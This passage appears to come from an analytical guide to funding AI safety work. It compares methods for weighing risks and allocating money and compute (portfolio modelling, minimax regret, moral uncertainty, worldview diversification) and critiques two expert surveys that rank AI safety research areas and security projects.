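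*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that half of a company's present safety learning would continue without any dedicated computing power (compute), for example by studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. On these assumptions, doubling that share from 5% to 10% would speed up learning by only about a fifth. They describe one company's compute, so the result is of little use for predicting how grants to outside researchers would perform.

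### Setting limits instead of weights

A funder can also avoid weights by pursuing one goal as far as possible and setting limits on the others. The table shows what the invented programmes would achieve in pairs, for a funder with $11 million.

| Package (invented) | Loss-of-control risk removed | Misuse risk removed | Concentration-of-power risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 9% | 4% | 4% |
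| B and C | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| A and B | 6% | 9% | 1% |
| C and D | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| A and D | 3% | 11% | 5% |
| A and C | 2% | 11% | 3% |

If the funder cares mainly about loss of control and sets no limits, it should choose B and D. If it requires removing at least 5% of misuse risk, it should choose A and B. If it also wants to remove at least 3% of concentration-of-power risk, it should choose C and D.

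People may find it easier to name a minimum than a weight, but a minimum still involves a trade-off. Raising the minimum for misuse from 4% to 5% means giving up 3 percentage points of loss-of-control reduction. A funder that thinks this is too much to give up should lower the minimum. It therefore helps to try several minimums and compare what each one would sacrifice before choosing.

Gan uses this method for an AI company during a "takeoff period", in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The company divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its models more powerful. A regulator wants to minimise the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. It lets customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during takeoff, and no advance in capability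 may arrive more than 12 months late.

At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months. Capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety 5% and customers 45%, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If customers give up a fixed share of compute, safety can have 14.8% under the cap, which lowers the probability to 58%. A front-loaded plan lowers it to 51% for the same loss of services. It gives safety more than a third of the compute at first and returns to 5% halfway through the advance in capability. Front-loading works better because early safety research protects against everything that comes later. Early compute is also less valuable to customers, because the company's total compute doubles every six months and its models are still improving.

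Here too, the best plan makes an extra unit of compute worth the same in each use, whenever the company is free to adjust all three shares. The cap on lost services determines how much a unit of service counts, so it takes the place of a weight. The table shows the lowest probabilities Gan found for different caps, assuming that all the compute used for capability research can serve customers after takeoff.

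| Cap on lost services | Probability of catastrophe | Percentage points removed per extra 1% of services |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 51% | 2.1 |
| 34.5% | 34% | 0.7 |
| 69.1% | 21% | 0.4 |

A regulator that stops at 11.5% when it could choose 34.5% is accepting 17 percentage points more risk to save 23% of services.

Limits can also conflict. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines when a regulator can promise both a maximum risk and a deadline. Waiting does less harm than it seems because compute is growing. A company that starts a year late can match the full-speed research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

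### Where Gan's probabilities come from

Gan says the probabilities are not estimates. The 75% and the figure behind the productivity of safety research both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. Gan set the productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75% to 40%. In effect, Gan assumes that time for safety research is very valuable, and then calculates how best to use it.

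When Gan starts from 25% instead, the front-loaded plan lowers the probability to 14%. In both cases the plan cuts the total hazard *H* by about half, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15, where the probability is *P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Gan assumed that the pause would have the same proportional effect in both cases, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

The model also assumes that the danger ends with takeoff. In a test where the danger continues after takeoff, a constant plan with the same 11.5% cap leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

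### Should customers or capability research supply the compute?

Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now but doesn't delay progress. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance but also prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing models. In Gan's main case, the extra time outweighs the longer exposure, so moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research removes 25% more hazard than moving one from customers.

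However, the delay also hurts customers, because better models arrive later and takeoff ends later. When takeoff ends, the company no longer needs compute for capability research. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much of that compute customers could then use.

| Customers' share of compute after takeoff | Hazard removed per unit of lost services, if customers pay | If capability research pays |
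|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Capability research should supply compute as well as customers when the share is below the break-even point of 63.5%. Above that, taking compute from customers loses less value. The threshold is the same whether the full-speed probability is 75% or 25%, so people who disagree about the size of the risk could still agree on where the compute should come from.

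They would also need to agree on how quickly the value of extra services falls. Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of their quantity. If the power is 1/4 instead of 1/2, capability research is the cheaper source however much compute customers can use later. If it is 3/4, customers are cheaper in both rows of the table. Gan regards this curve as a choice about how to value services, not something the model estimates.

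Cutting capability research causes less delay when it already has a large share of compute, and above 64% it causes less delay than cutting the other source in every case. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's true share could be below 64%.

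## What if experts or funders disagree about the weights?

The funder's weights were 0.5 for loss of control, 0.3 for misuse and 0.2 for concentration of power. Other people might put loss of control at 0.1 or 0.8. To see how much this matters, we can vary that weight and keep splitting the remainder 3 to 2 between misuse and concentration of power.

| Weight on loss of control | Best value per dollar (invented) | Best package at $11M |
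|---|---|---|
| Below 0.23 | A: Misuse safeguards | A and D |
| 0.23 to 0.385 | C: Evaluation | A and D |
| 0.385 to 0.70 | C: Evaluation | B and D |
| Above 0.70 | B: Alignment research | B and D |

Governance (D) is in the best package at every weight, although it never has the best value per dollar. With $11 million, the funder can afford any two programmes but no three, so the best package is the two with the highest total scores, and D always ranks first or second. Its value per dollar is always below C's because it costs $2 million more, but at this budget the funder can't spend that $2 million on anything else on the list.

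### Programmes that belong in every good package

*Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2007) develops this kind of check into a method called robust portfolio modelling. Instead of choosing exact weights, the funder can give ranges or just say that one swing is worth more than another. It can give ranges for the scores too. An analyst then looks for the packages that no other affordable package dominates. One package dominates another if it scores at least as high for every allowed combination of weights and scores, and higher for some.

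The funder can then check which programmes these packages contain. Liesiö (2008), in *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation*, sorts projects into three groups. Core projects belong to all the non-dominated packages, exterior projects to none, and borderline projects to some but not all. The funder can accept the core projects, reject the exterior ones and concentrate on the borderline ones. Learning more about a core or exterior project's score cannot shorten the list of non-dominated packages.

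Suppose the experts' weights on loss of control range from 0.1 to 0.8. A package's score changes in a straight line with the weight, so an analyst only needs to compare packages at 0.1 and 0.8. *Fortifying Critical Infrastructure Networks with Multicriteria Portfolio Decision Analysis* (2025), which applies the method to Finnish railway stations, uses the same shortcut for several weights at once. In the invented example, the package A+D dominates A+C, and B+D dominates B+C. The remaining packages are A+B, A+D, B+D and C+D.

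Governance is in three of these four packages, so strictly it is a borderline project, but it is in every package that could be the best. Tervonen, Liesiö and Salo (2017), in *Modeling project preferences in multiattribute portfolio decision analysis*, call such packages "potentially optimal". A package can be non-dominated without being potentially optimal. For example, the package of A and B beats B and D when the weight is below 0.13, and beats A and D when it is above 0.52, but at every weight some other package does better. If everyone agreed that the weight was at least 0.13, B and D would dominate A and B, and governance would be a core project on either definition.

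The case for governance also holds under some other changes. If D removed only 2% of concentration-of-power risk instead of 4%, it would still be in the best package at every weight. If the funder drops the 3-to-2 split and lets all three weights vary, the best package can exclude D only when concentration of power has a weight below 0.10. For example, with equal weights on misuse and loss of control and zero weight on concentration of power, the best package is A and B.

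Changing the budget has a larger effect, especially on evaluation.

| Budget | Best package (invented), by weight on loss of control |
|---|---|
| $8M | A and C below 0.13; C and D from 0.13 to 0.85; B alone above 0.85 |
| $11M | A and D below 0.385; B and D above |
| $12M | A, C and D below 0.61; B and D above |
| $14M | A, C and D below 0.385; B, C and D above |

C is always in the best package at $14 million but never at $11 million. An analyst should therefore repeat the exercise for each plausible budget.

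Robust portfolio modelling can help a group agree without settling on one weight. In the $11 million example, the experts only need to discuss whether A or B should join D. Liesiö describes a telecommunications company whose staff rated possible products by email on expected profit, market risk and technology risk. The analysts gave them the share of non-dominated packages that included each product, and the staff then chose the final range in a workshop. Tervonen and colleagues also work backwards from a choice to the weights it implies. For instance, a board member who insists on funding A with $11 million is implying a weight below 0.385, if the 3-to-2 split is right. The board can then ask whether the member believes the weight is that low.

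If every score has a wide range, the method can be too cautious because almost every programme becomes borderline. *Adjustable robustness for multi-attribute project portfolio selection* (Fliedner and Liesiö, 2016) reduces this problem by limiting how many scores can differ from their most likely values at the same time.

### Choosing the smallest regret

Robust portfolio modelling leaves the funder to choose between A and B. The funder can make that choice with a decision rule such as minimax regret. A package's regret on a given view is how much less value it has than the package that is best on that view. The funder finds each package's largest regret across the views and picks the package for which this is smallest. The table applies this rule to two experts, one who gives loss of control a weight of 0.1 and another who gives it 0.8.

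| Package (invented), at $11M | Value at 0.1 | Value at 0.8 | Largest regret | Lowest value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 79.8 | 95.5 | 44.5 | 79.8 | 87.6 |
| A and D | 124.3 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 95.4 |
| B and D | 78.0 | 134.0 | 46.3 | 78.0 | 106.0 |
| C and D | 102.8 | 87.7 | 46.3 | 87.7 | 95.3 |

The rule selects A and B, so it drops governance. This package includes each expert's favourite programme but leaves out D, the second choice of both. The first expert loses 44.5 points because B replaces D, and the second loses 38.5 because A replaces D. If B and D were funded instead, the second expert would lose nothing, but the first would lose 46.3 points.

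Robust portfolio modelling and minimax regret give different answers. Robust portfolio modelling supports funding governance because governance is in every package that could be the best. Minimax regret can choose a package that is never the best, as long as it is never far behind. Other rules also give different answers. Choosing the package whose lowest value is highest, a rule that Liesiö mentions, gives C and D, while choosing the package with the highest average gives B and D.

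The package of A and B leads the next one by less than two points, and that lead disappears if the first expert's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.13. The choice can also change when a package that the funder had already rejected becomes unavailable. Suppose that A and D share a key member of staff, so the funder cannot support both. The first expert's best remaining package is A and C, with 104.6 points. The largest regret falls to 38.5 for A and B and to 26.6 for B and D, so the rule now picks B and D instead of A and B.

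Minimax regret also assumes that a point is worth the same to both experts. In the table, each expert's weights add up to 1, but their values don't require this. Suppose instead that both experts put the same value on removing 8% of misuse risk. The second expert then thinks loss of control matters far more than the first does, and neither thinks the other risks matter less. The second expert's regrets become much larger than the first's, and the rule picks B and D. If they instead put the same value on removing 6% of loss-of-control risk, the first expert's regrets become larger and the rule picks A and D. Each expert ranks the packages the same way in all three cases.

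### Do the experts disagree about facts or values?

A weight combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. If losing control is about as bad as the other two outcomes, and the funder's other judgements stay the same, a weight of 0.1 corresponds to a risk of 0.6% and a weight of 0.8 to a risk of 20%. Two experts with those weights might therefore share the same values and disagree only about the probability of losing control.

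Experts might also choose the same weight for different reasons. The two in this table both choose 0.8 until research shows that the risk of losing control is only 1%.

| Expert (invented) | Original risk estimate | Badness relative to the other outcomes | Weight before | Weight after | Best package after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.17 | A and D |
| Second | 5% | 4 | 0.8 | 0.44 | B and D |

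The research changes the first expert's choice but not the second's. The funder should therefore ask experts for probabilities and values separately before choosing a rule for combining their views. It can then combine the experts' probabilities and decide for itself how bad each outcome would be. The Government Analysis Function recommends this division of labour.

If the disagreement is about facts, the funder can calculate the value of research in the same way as the value of a test. Suppose it thinks weights of 0.1 and 0.8 are equally likely to be right. Without research, it should choose B and D, which have an average value of 106. If a study could reveal the right weight before the funder had to decide, it would choose A and D in one case and B and D in the other, for an average of 129.1. The gain of 23.1 points is the most that any study could be worth. At the rate B and D achieve,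 that gain would cost about $2.4 million. If the outcomes are equally bad, the choice between A and B changes at a risk of about 3.1%, so the funder gains nothing by learning whether the risk is 10% or 20%, because its choice would be the same.

No study of AI systems can show how much worse it would be to lose control of them than to live under a group whose power nobody can check. People change their values after discussion or reflection, but a funder can't count on them to agree before it has to make grants.

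### Averaging across moral views

Philosophers call doubt about which values are right "moral uncertainty". A simple rule is to follow the view one is most confident in, but the result depends on how one divides up the views. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10% confident in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has 9%, so under this rule the person would follow egoism, despite being 90% sure it is wrong.

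MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a different rule, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral view is how strong the reasons for it are, according to that view. The rule multiplies this by one's confidence in the view and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness of *a* = *p*₁*CW*₁(*a*) + *p*₂*CW*₂(*a*) + … + *pₙCWₙ*(*a*)

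*CW*₁(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of option *a* on the first view, and *p*₁ is the confidence in that view. If the weights of 0.1 and 0.8 reflect different values and the funder gives each a 50% chance of being right, the rule selects B and D, which have the highest average in the earlier table. It selects A and D instead if the funder has less than 41% confidence in the second view.

Defenders of the rule argue mainly by analogy with uncertainty about facts. People who don't know the facts can multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and defenders see no good reason to treat moral doubt differently.

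One objection is that the rule is fanatical, because a very unlikely view can determine the decision if the stakes are high enough under that view. Suppose the funder is 99% confident in the first view, which gives 10 points to the loss-of-control swing, 54 to misuse and 36 to concentration of power. The funder gives a 1% chance to a view with the same points for misuse and concentration of power but 1,000 times as many for loss of control, perhaps because losing control would also affect all future generations. The average for loss of control rises from 10 points to about 110, which is 55% of the new total, so the funder switches from A and D to B and D.

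Newberry and Ord point out that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks. They cite Beckstead, who showed that for ordinary uncertainty every approach is reckless, too timid or intransitive (its preferences can form a circle). A defender of averaging could therefore accept some fanaticism as the least bad of these three flaws.

The other main objection is that moral views may have no common scale. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, compare one theory that only permits or forbids actions with another that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It is hard to see what would make doing something the first theory forbids as bad as losing some amount of welfare under the second. The regret calculation had the same problem.

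The usual reply is to rescale the views, for example by giving each the same variance, so that none counts for more simply because its numbers are more spread out. If the funder does this across the six pairs it can afford, the confidence needed for B and D rises from 41% to 48%. But Newberry and Ord note that rescaling can conflict with other principles of rational choice. In this example, adding or removing a package can change the variances and so change which of the others ranks first.

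### A parliament of moral views

Newberry and Ord suggest imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The delegates can bargain before they vote, and they believe that a lottery will then pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group could win such a lottery, so the majority has a reason to offer it concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so that an option almost everyone rejects can't be chosen by chance.

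They illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% confidence in a view that counts only human welfare and favours pork pie, 30% in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on pork. Linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But the delegates who care about clams object to it strongly, and nobody objects strongly to lentil curry. Newberry and Ord therefore expect the parliament to settle on the curry, even though it is most delegates' second or third choice.

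The invented funder's parliament would find no such compromise. Suppose 55% of the delegates support the weight of 0.1 and 45% support 0.8. The first group wants A and D, the second wants B and D, and both prefer the lottery to either A and B or C and D. The majority therefore gets A and D. Averaging would select B and D, because the second group loses 67.5 points if it is outvoted and the first loses 46.3. The parliament ignores that difference because it never compares one view's points with another's. This protects it from fanaticism, but it may overlook a view for which much more really is at stake.

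The parliament's preferences can also be intransitive. If three equally large groups of delegates rank the options in different orders, two-thirds may prefer X to Y, two-thirds Y to Z and two-thirds Z to X. A funder that makes one grant at a time could then end up with a set of grants that is worse, on every view, than another set it could have chosen. Newberry and Ord reply that this problem shrinks as the parliament considers more decisions together, since delegates can give way on small matters to win on large ones. It would disappear if the parliament made all of the funder's decisions at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide. A funder could reasonably compromise by considering a whole year's budget together.

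### Worldview diversification

Large funders more often divide their money. Karnofsky explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) why Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, did so. He defines a worldview as a set of debatable beliefs, which can be about facts, values or how to deal with uncertainty, that favours a certain kind of giving. The policy is to put significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

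He begins with the case against it. His estimates implied that campaigns to free hens from cages did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charity if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's. If a human year counts 100 times as much, the campaigns are still 100 times better. If hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do no good. The two causes are about equally good only if the value of a hen's year falls within a narrow range, so one cause is probably far better than the other, and it might seem best to give all the money to the one that a funder thinks is better.

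Karnofsky replies that he considers the plausible worldviews roughly equal in expected value once he allows for doubts about his way of calculating it. Diminishing returns can then make it best to spread the money among them. He accepts that this argument probably fails if one worldview offers opportunities orders of magnitude better than the others.

He also imagines people with different values agreeing, before they know who will be rich, that whoever becomes rich will spend some money on the causes that matter most to the others. If ten times the money does only twice as much good, a rich person who shares equally among ten causes loses half of what they could have achieved for their own, while everyone else gains far more than that. This argument does not need a common scale for the ten causes, but each person must judge how quickly returns diminish in their own cause.

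Coefficient Giving still divides its funding among different worldviews. *Worldview Diversification* lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The grantmaker now considers moral disagreement the most compelling reason to diversify, because there may be no neutral way to rank such different values. It therefore allocates money broadly according to how credible it finds each worldview. It acknowledges that it has no precise formula for doing this, and that the result will not maximise impact by any single standard.

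Without a formula, a lot depends on judgement. For example, if a funder splits one worldview into two, it has to divide its confidence in the original between them. Otherwise that worldview gets too much money, as governance did when the funder split it into national and international work.

Dividing the money can also waste it. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor, Jane, who is torn between a view that favours creating more happy people and a view that opposes creating anyone. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two cancel out. Both views would prefer her to buy malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore propose giving an imaginary representative of each view a share of the money and letting the representatives make deals. If they can agree on something better for both, they choose the option *a* with the largest value of

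(*CW*₁(*a*) − *CW*₁(*d*)) × (*CW*₂(*a*) − *CW*₂(*d*))

where *d* is what would happen without a deal. Multiplying either view's numbers by a constant doesn't change which option wins, so the views need no common scale.

This is harder to apply when programmes can't be partly funded. Suppose the invented funder divides its $11 million equally between representatives of the two views, giving each $5.5 million. The first representative buys A. The second would like B, but it costs $6 million, so they buy D. B goes unfunded only because it costs more than half of the budget. A and D together are the first representative's favourite package, so that representative has no reason to make a deal.

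### When does spreading money reduce risk?

Like an investor, a funder can diversify to limit the damage from one failure, but only if its grants don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a funder has $2 million for alignment research, and each $1 million has a 50% chance of removing 2% of loss-of-control risk. If it puts everything into one method, it has a 50% chance of removing 4% and a 50% chance of removing nothing. If it splits the money between two independent methods, it has a 25% chance of removing 4%, a 50% chance of removing 2% and a 25% chance of removing nothing.

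If both methods work only when developers can read a model's reasoning, they succeed or fail together, and splitting the money between them doesn't reduce the risk. To hedge, the funder needs a second method that works when the first fails. If exactly one of the two is sure to work, splitting the money always removes 2%. Liesiö similarly distinguishes uncertainties that affect a single project from those that affect many at once. Funders can deal with the first kind project by project, but for the second they need to look at the whole package.

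The expected reduction is 2% in each of these cases. A risk-neutral funder cares only about the expected reduction, so it has no reason to prefer one case to another. If one method had a 60% chance of success and the other 50%, putting all the money into the first would give an expected reduction of 2.4%, compared with 2.2% for an equal split.

A funder can be risk-neutral about grants and still be very worried about catastrophes. If the risk of losing control is 5%, a grant with a 50% chance of removing 4% of that risk leaves an overall risk of 4.9%. A grant that is certain to remove 2% of the risk also leaves 4.9%, so a funder that wants to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible should be indifferent between the two. Karnofsky argues that funders also have less reason than investors to fear failure, because a funder that does no good faces nothing comparable to bankruptcy.

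The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about weights, if the funder is willing to average across views. C and D score 102.8 on one view and 87.7 on the other, so they are a good hedge. B and D could score as low as 78, but they average almost 11 points more than C and D. A risk-neutral funder with equal confidence in both views should choose B and D, unless it has a good use for the $3 million that C and D would save.

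Such a funder may still have practical reasons to support several areas. Karnofsky's main reason is option value, since a funder with staff and contacts in several areas can move quickly if its views change. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that smaller donors have less reason to diversify. If larger funders already support several areas, a small donor can give everything to the one it thinks best, and funding across the field will still be diversified.

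## What have expert rankings of AI safety and security work found?

A funder that can't estimate every programme's effect could start from an existing expert ranking. Three recent studies rank technical research areas, security projects and risks. Each uses a different formula to turn experts' ratings into scores, and some of the results depend heavily on the formula or on a few people.

### Technical research areas

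O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked experts about research on making AI reliable and secure. They divided the field into 105 areas, from interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its answers) to the security of data centres. The 53 people who took part rated only the areas they knew. They said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

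- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is its mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, so the maximum is 25. The table shows the top ten, with the number of raters in brackets.

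| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
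| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Metrics and evaluations for groups of AI agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of groups of AI agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

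Six of the ten are evaluation work. Theoretical research ranked lowest, and a study of how training reaches a solution (optimisation and loss landscapes) came last at 4.67.

Multiplying the two makes sense for the same reason as in 80,000 Hours' framework, provided that the ratings measure amounts. Dividing by cost is unnecessary because the sum is $10 million for every area. Since the question is about additional money, experts could also allow for how neglected each area is.

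But the ratings measure how strongly people agree, not how much the risk would fall. Someone who is certain that an area would reduce the risk by just enough to count as "significant" should answer 5, and so should someone who is certain it would halve the risk. So a promise score of 20 doesn't mean twice the benefit of a score of 10.

The starting point of the scale is also arbitrary. An area that $10 million could not advance at all would still get 1 for tractability, not 0. However, subtracting 1 from every rating, so that the scale runs from 0 to 4, leaves the top ten areas in the same order, because all of them do well on both questions.

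The small number of raters is a bigger problem. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it 5. It would have fallen to third if one of them had given it 4, or tied for fourth if another person had rated it 3. Detecting hidden capabilities ranks sixth, but its place is better supported because 16 people rated it and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area in the survey.

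Each area also had its own raters, so an area with generous raters would rank above an equally promising one with strict raters. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written about each area, and about a tenth of the 515 they invited replied. They report that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, and take this as a strong signal to funders. The signal is weaker if many respondents were rating their own areas.

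O'Brien and colleagues also list the 15 most promising areas. They say they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 scored lower on tractability: safety in interactions between agents (3.86) and understanding the limits of models' reasoning (3.5). The list actually contains the 15 areas with the highest promise scores. Applying the stated rule would replace those two with communication between agents and aligning AI with a plurality of values, which ranked 16th and 19th, and would leave the top ten unchanged.

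### What the $10 million limit leaves out

Some areas rank low because $10 million is too little for them. Access control and interface hardening, which protects models from intruders, scores 4.75 for importance, the same as the deception evaluations in third place, but only 2.75 for tractability, so it ranks 44th. A low tractability score at $10 million doesn't show that $100 million would be wasted. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list such areas separately, as candidates for larger, multi-year programmes. A funder with a big budget should pay more attention to that list than to the promise scores.

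An average can also hide deep disagreement. Twelve experts rated the tractability of building AI systems that developers can verify are safe. Their ratings averaged 3.33 on a five-point scale, but the standard deviation was 1.7, so some expected real progress from $10 million and others expected very little. They disagreed about a question of fact, and a funder could learn more from the two groups' reasons than from the average.

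O'Brien and colleagues left out governance work to concentrate on technical research. They then dropped another 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings for importance or tractability. These include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, and the only area explicitly about reducing concentration of power. The survey therefore has no scores for most of what programme D does, or for the invented funder's third risk.

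The answers are also getting old, because the survey closed in March 2025 and the effect of another $10 million depends on what other funders and developers have done since.

### Security projects and the effort they take

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried to include cost. Researchers from RAND, a policy research organisation, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, first interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts at a workshop suggested more and rated the importance of each one. Seven other people then rated the effort each project would take, which covers complexity and coordination as well as money. Finally, the researchers searched for existing efforts that were large enough to make substantial progress. They combined the results as follows:

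cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The next table shows some of the results. Gekker and colleagues published the first two columns. Dividing one by the other gives the third, which is roughly the value of the formula's denominator.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | 3.8 |
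| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39 |
| US strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI | 46.89 | 0.18 | 260 |
| Sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 | 330 |
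| Confidential computing (hardware that protects models while they run) | 42.73 | 0.02 | 2,100 |

The deterrence strategy has the highest importance of any project, more than five times that of the resource hub. But the hub comes out nearly 13 times as cost-effective, because the deterrence strategy's importance is divided by a denominator about 68 times as large.

Most of the 68-fold difference probably comes from the effort ratings, which must be on a scale that runs well beyond 5. If effort ran from 1 to 5, the strategy would need about 50 existing efforts behind it to reach a denominator of 260. That is hard to believe, since Gekker and colleagues describe the lack of a strategy as a significant gap in US policy. They also say that the number of existing efforts influenced the results less than importance or effort did. The ranking therefore depends more on seven people's views about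 effort than on 14 people's views about importance.

Experts in both studies considered confidential computing important but difficult. It scores 15.67 under O'Brien and colleagues' formula, about 74% of the top score, but less than 1% of the top score under Gekker and colleagues' formula. A funder who read only the first study might consider it a reasonable second choice, while one who read only the second would probably rule it out.

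### How one rating put a project first

Gekker and colleagues replaced importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. A project with one 5 and three 3s therefore scores 25.75, while a project with four 4s scores 10. On the original scale, the second project would have the higher average, 4 compared with 3.5.

The new numbers follow the wording of the experts' guide, and there is a good argument for using them. If a 5 means ten times as important as a 4, the ordinary average is the misleading one. For a funder who trusts all four experts equally, a one-in-four chance that the first project is worth 100 is better than a certain 10. O'Brien and colleagues' scale can't express a difference that large.

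The drawback is that one expert's high rating can determine the result. Only one set of 12 ratings fits the resource hub's published average and standard deviation: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. Their average is 2.75, below the middle of the scale. If the expert who gave the hub a 5 had given it a 4, its importance score would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33, moving it from first place to outside the top ten.

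The new scale also changes which project ranks as the most important. The deterrence strategy's average fits only nine ratings (four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2), while the average for sharing intelligence fits twelve (five 5s, six 4s and a 3). Sharing intelligence leads by 4.33 to 4.0 on the original scale, but the deterrence strategy leads by 46.89 to 46.75 on the new one.

Gekker and colleagues warn that the new scale may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the results sensitive to individual experts' ratings. A funder could deal with this by recalculating the ranking, leaving out each expert in turn, and relying only on projects that stay near the top.

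### An average share or a marginal one?

The "+1" in the formula stands for the new project. If three groups are already working on a problem, a fourth is assigned a quarter of the value. This is an average share, although Gekker and colleagues call it a counterfactual adjustment. The counterfactual effect of the fourth group is what four groups achieve minus what three would have achieved.

The two can be very different. In the table, the first effort has a value of 1, and each column shows how much the next effort would add under a different assumption.

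| Existing efforts | Formula | Each effort covers new ground | Each has a 50% chance of solving the same problem | One effort is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0 |

In the fourth column, the chances are independent, and a new effort helps only if all the earlier ones fail. With three earlier efforts, that happens one time in eight.

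The formula still gives the correct marginal share if the first effort adds 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The total then grows roughly logarithmically, as it does under the usual argument for favouring neglected areas. In this case, importance has to mean the value of the first effort, not the value of solving the whole problem.

Security projects don't all follow that pattern. Another team working on secure code might study programs that nobody else has looked at, so dividing by the number of teams would undervalue its work. A second standard vocabulary for AI security could do harm, because the purpose of a standard is for everybody to use the same one. A funder should therefore ask how a new project relates to existing ones before dividing by the number of teams.

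The count gives equal weight to every effort that passes the size test, whether it has five staff or five hundred. It also misses confidential work in companies and governments, as Gekker and colleagues acknowledge, so a project can look more neglected than it is.

### A missing project and the authors' commercial interests

The protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies have the second-highest cost-effectiveness in the full results, at 1.74, but are missing from the published list of the ten most cost-effective projects. That list has red-teaming specifications second. Tenth on the list are background checks for staff with access to sensitive systems, which rank 11th in the full results, at 0.48.

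A note under one version of the cost-effectiveness list confirms that the assessment protocols aren't on it, and links this to an explanation of how Gekker and colleagues chose projects. That explanation covers a different change. They merged three projects about sharing information into one, and used the free place in the final set for the background checks. They don't say why they left the protocols off the cost-effectiveness list. It can't have been to avoid repeating projects from the list of the most important ones, which includes the protocols, because the framework for AI agents is on both lists.

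The omission looks like a matter of presentation, because both the study's main text and Irregular's announcement of it, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, list assessment protocols among the most cost-effective priorities. A funder using the formula should rank assessment protocols second.

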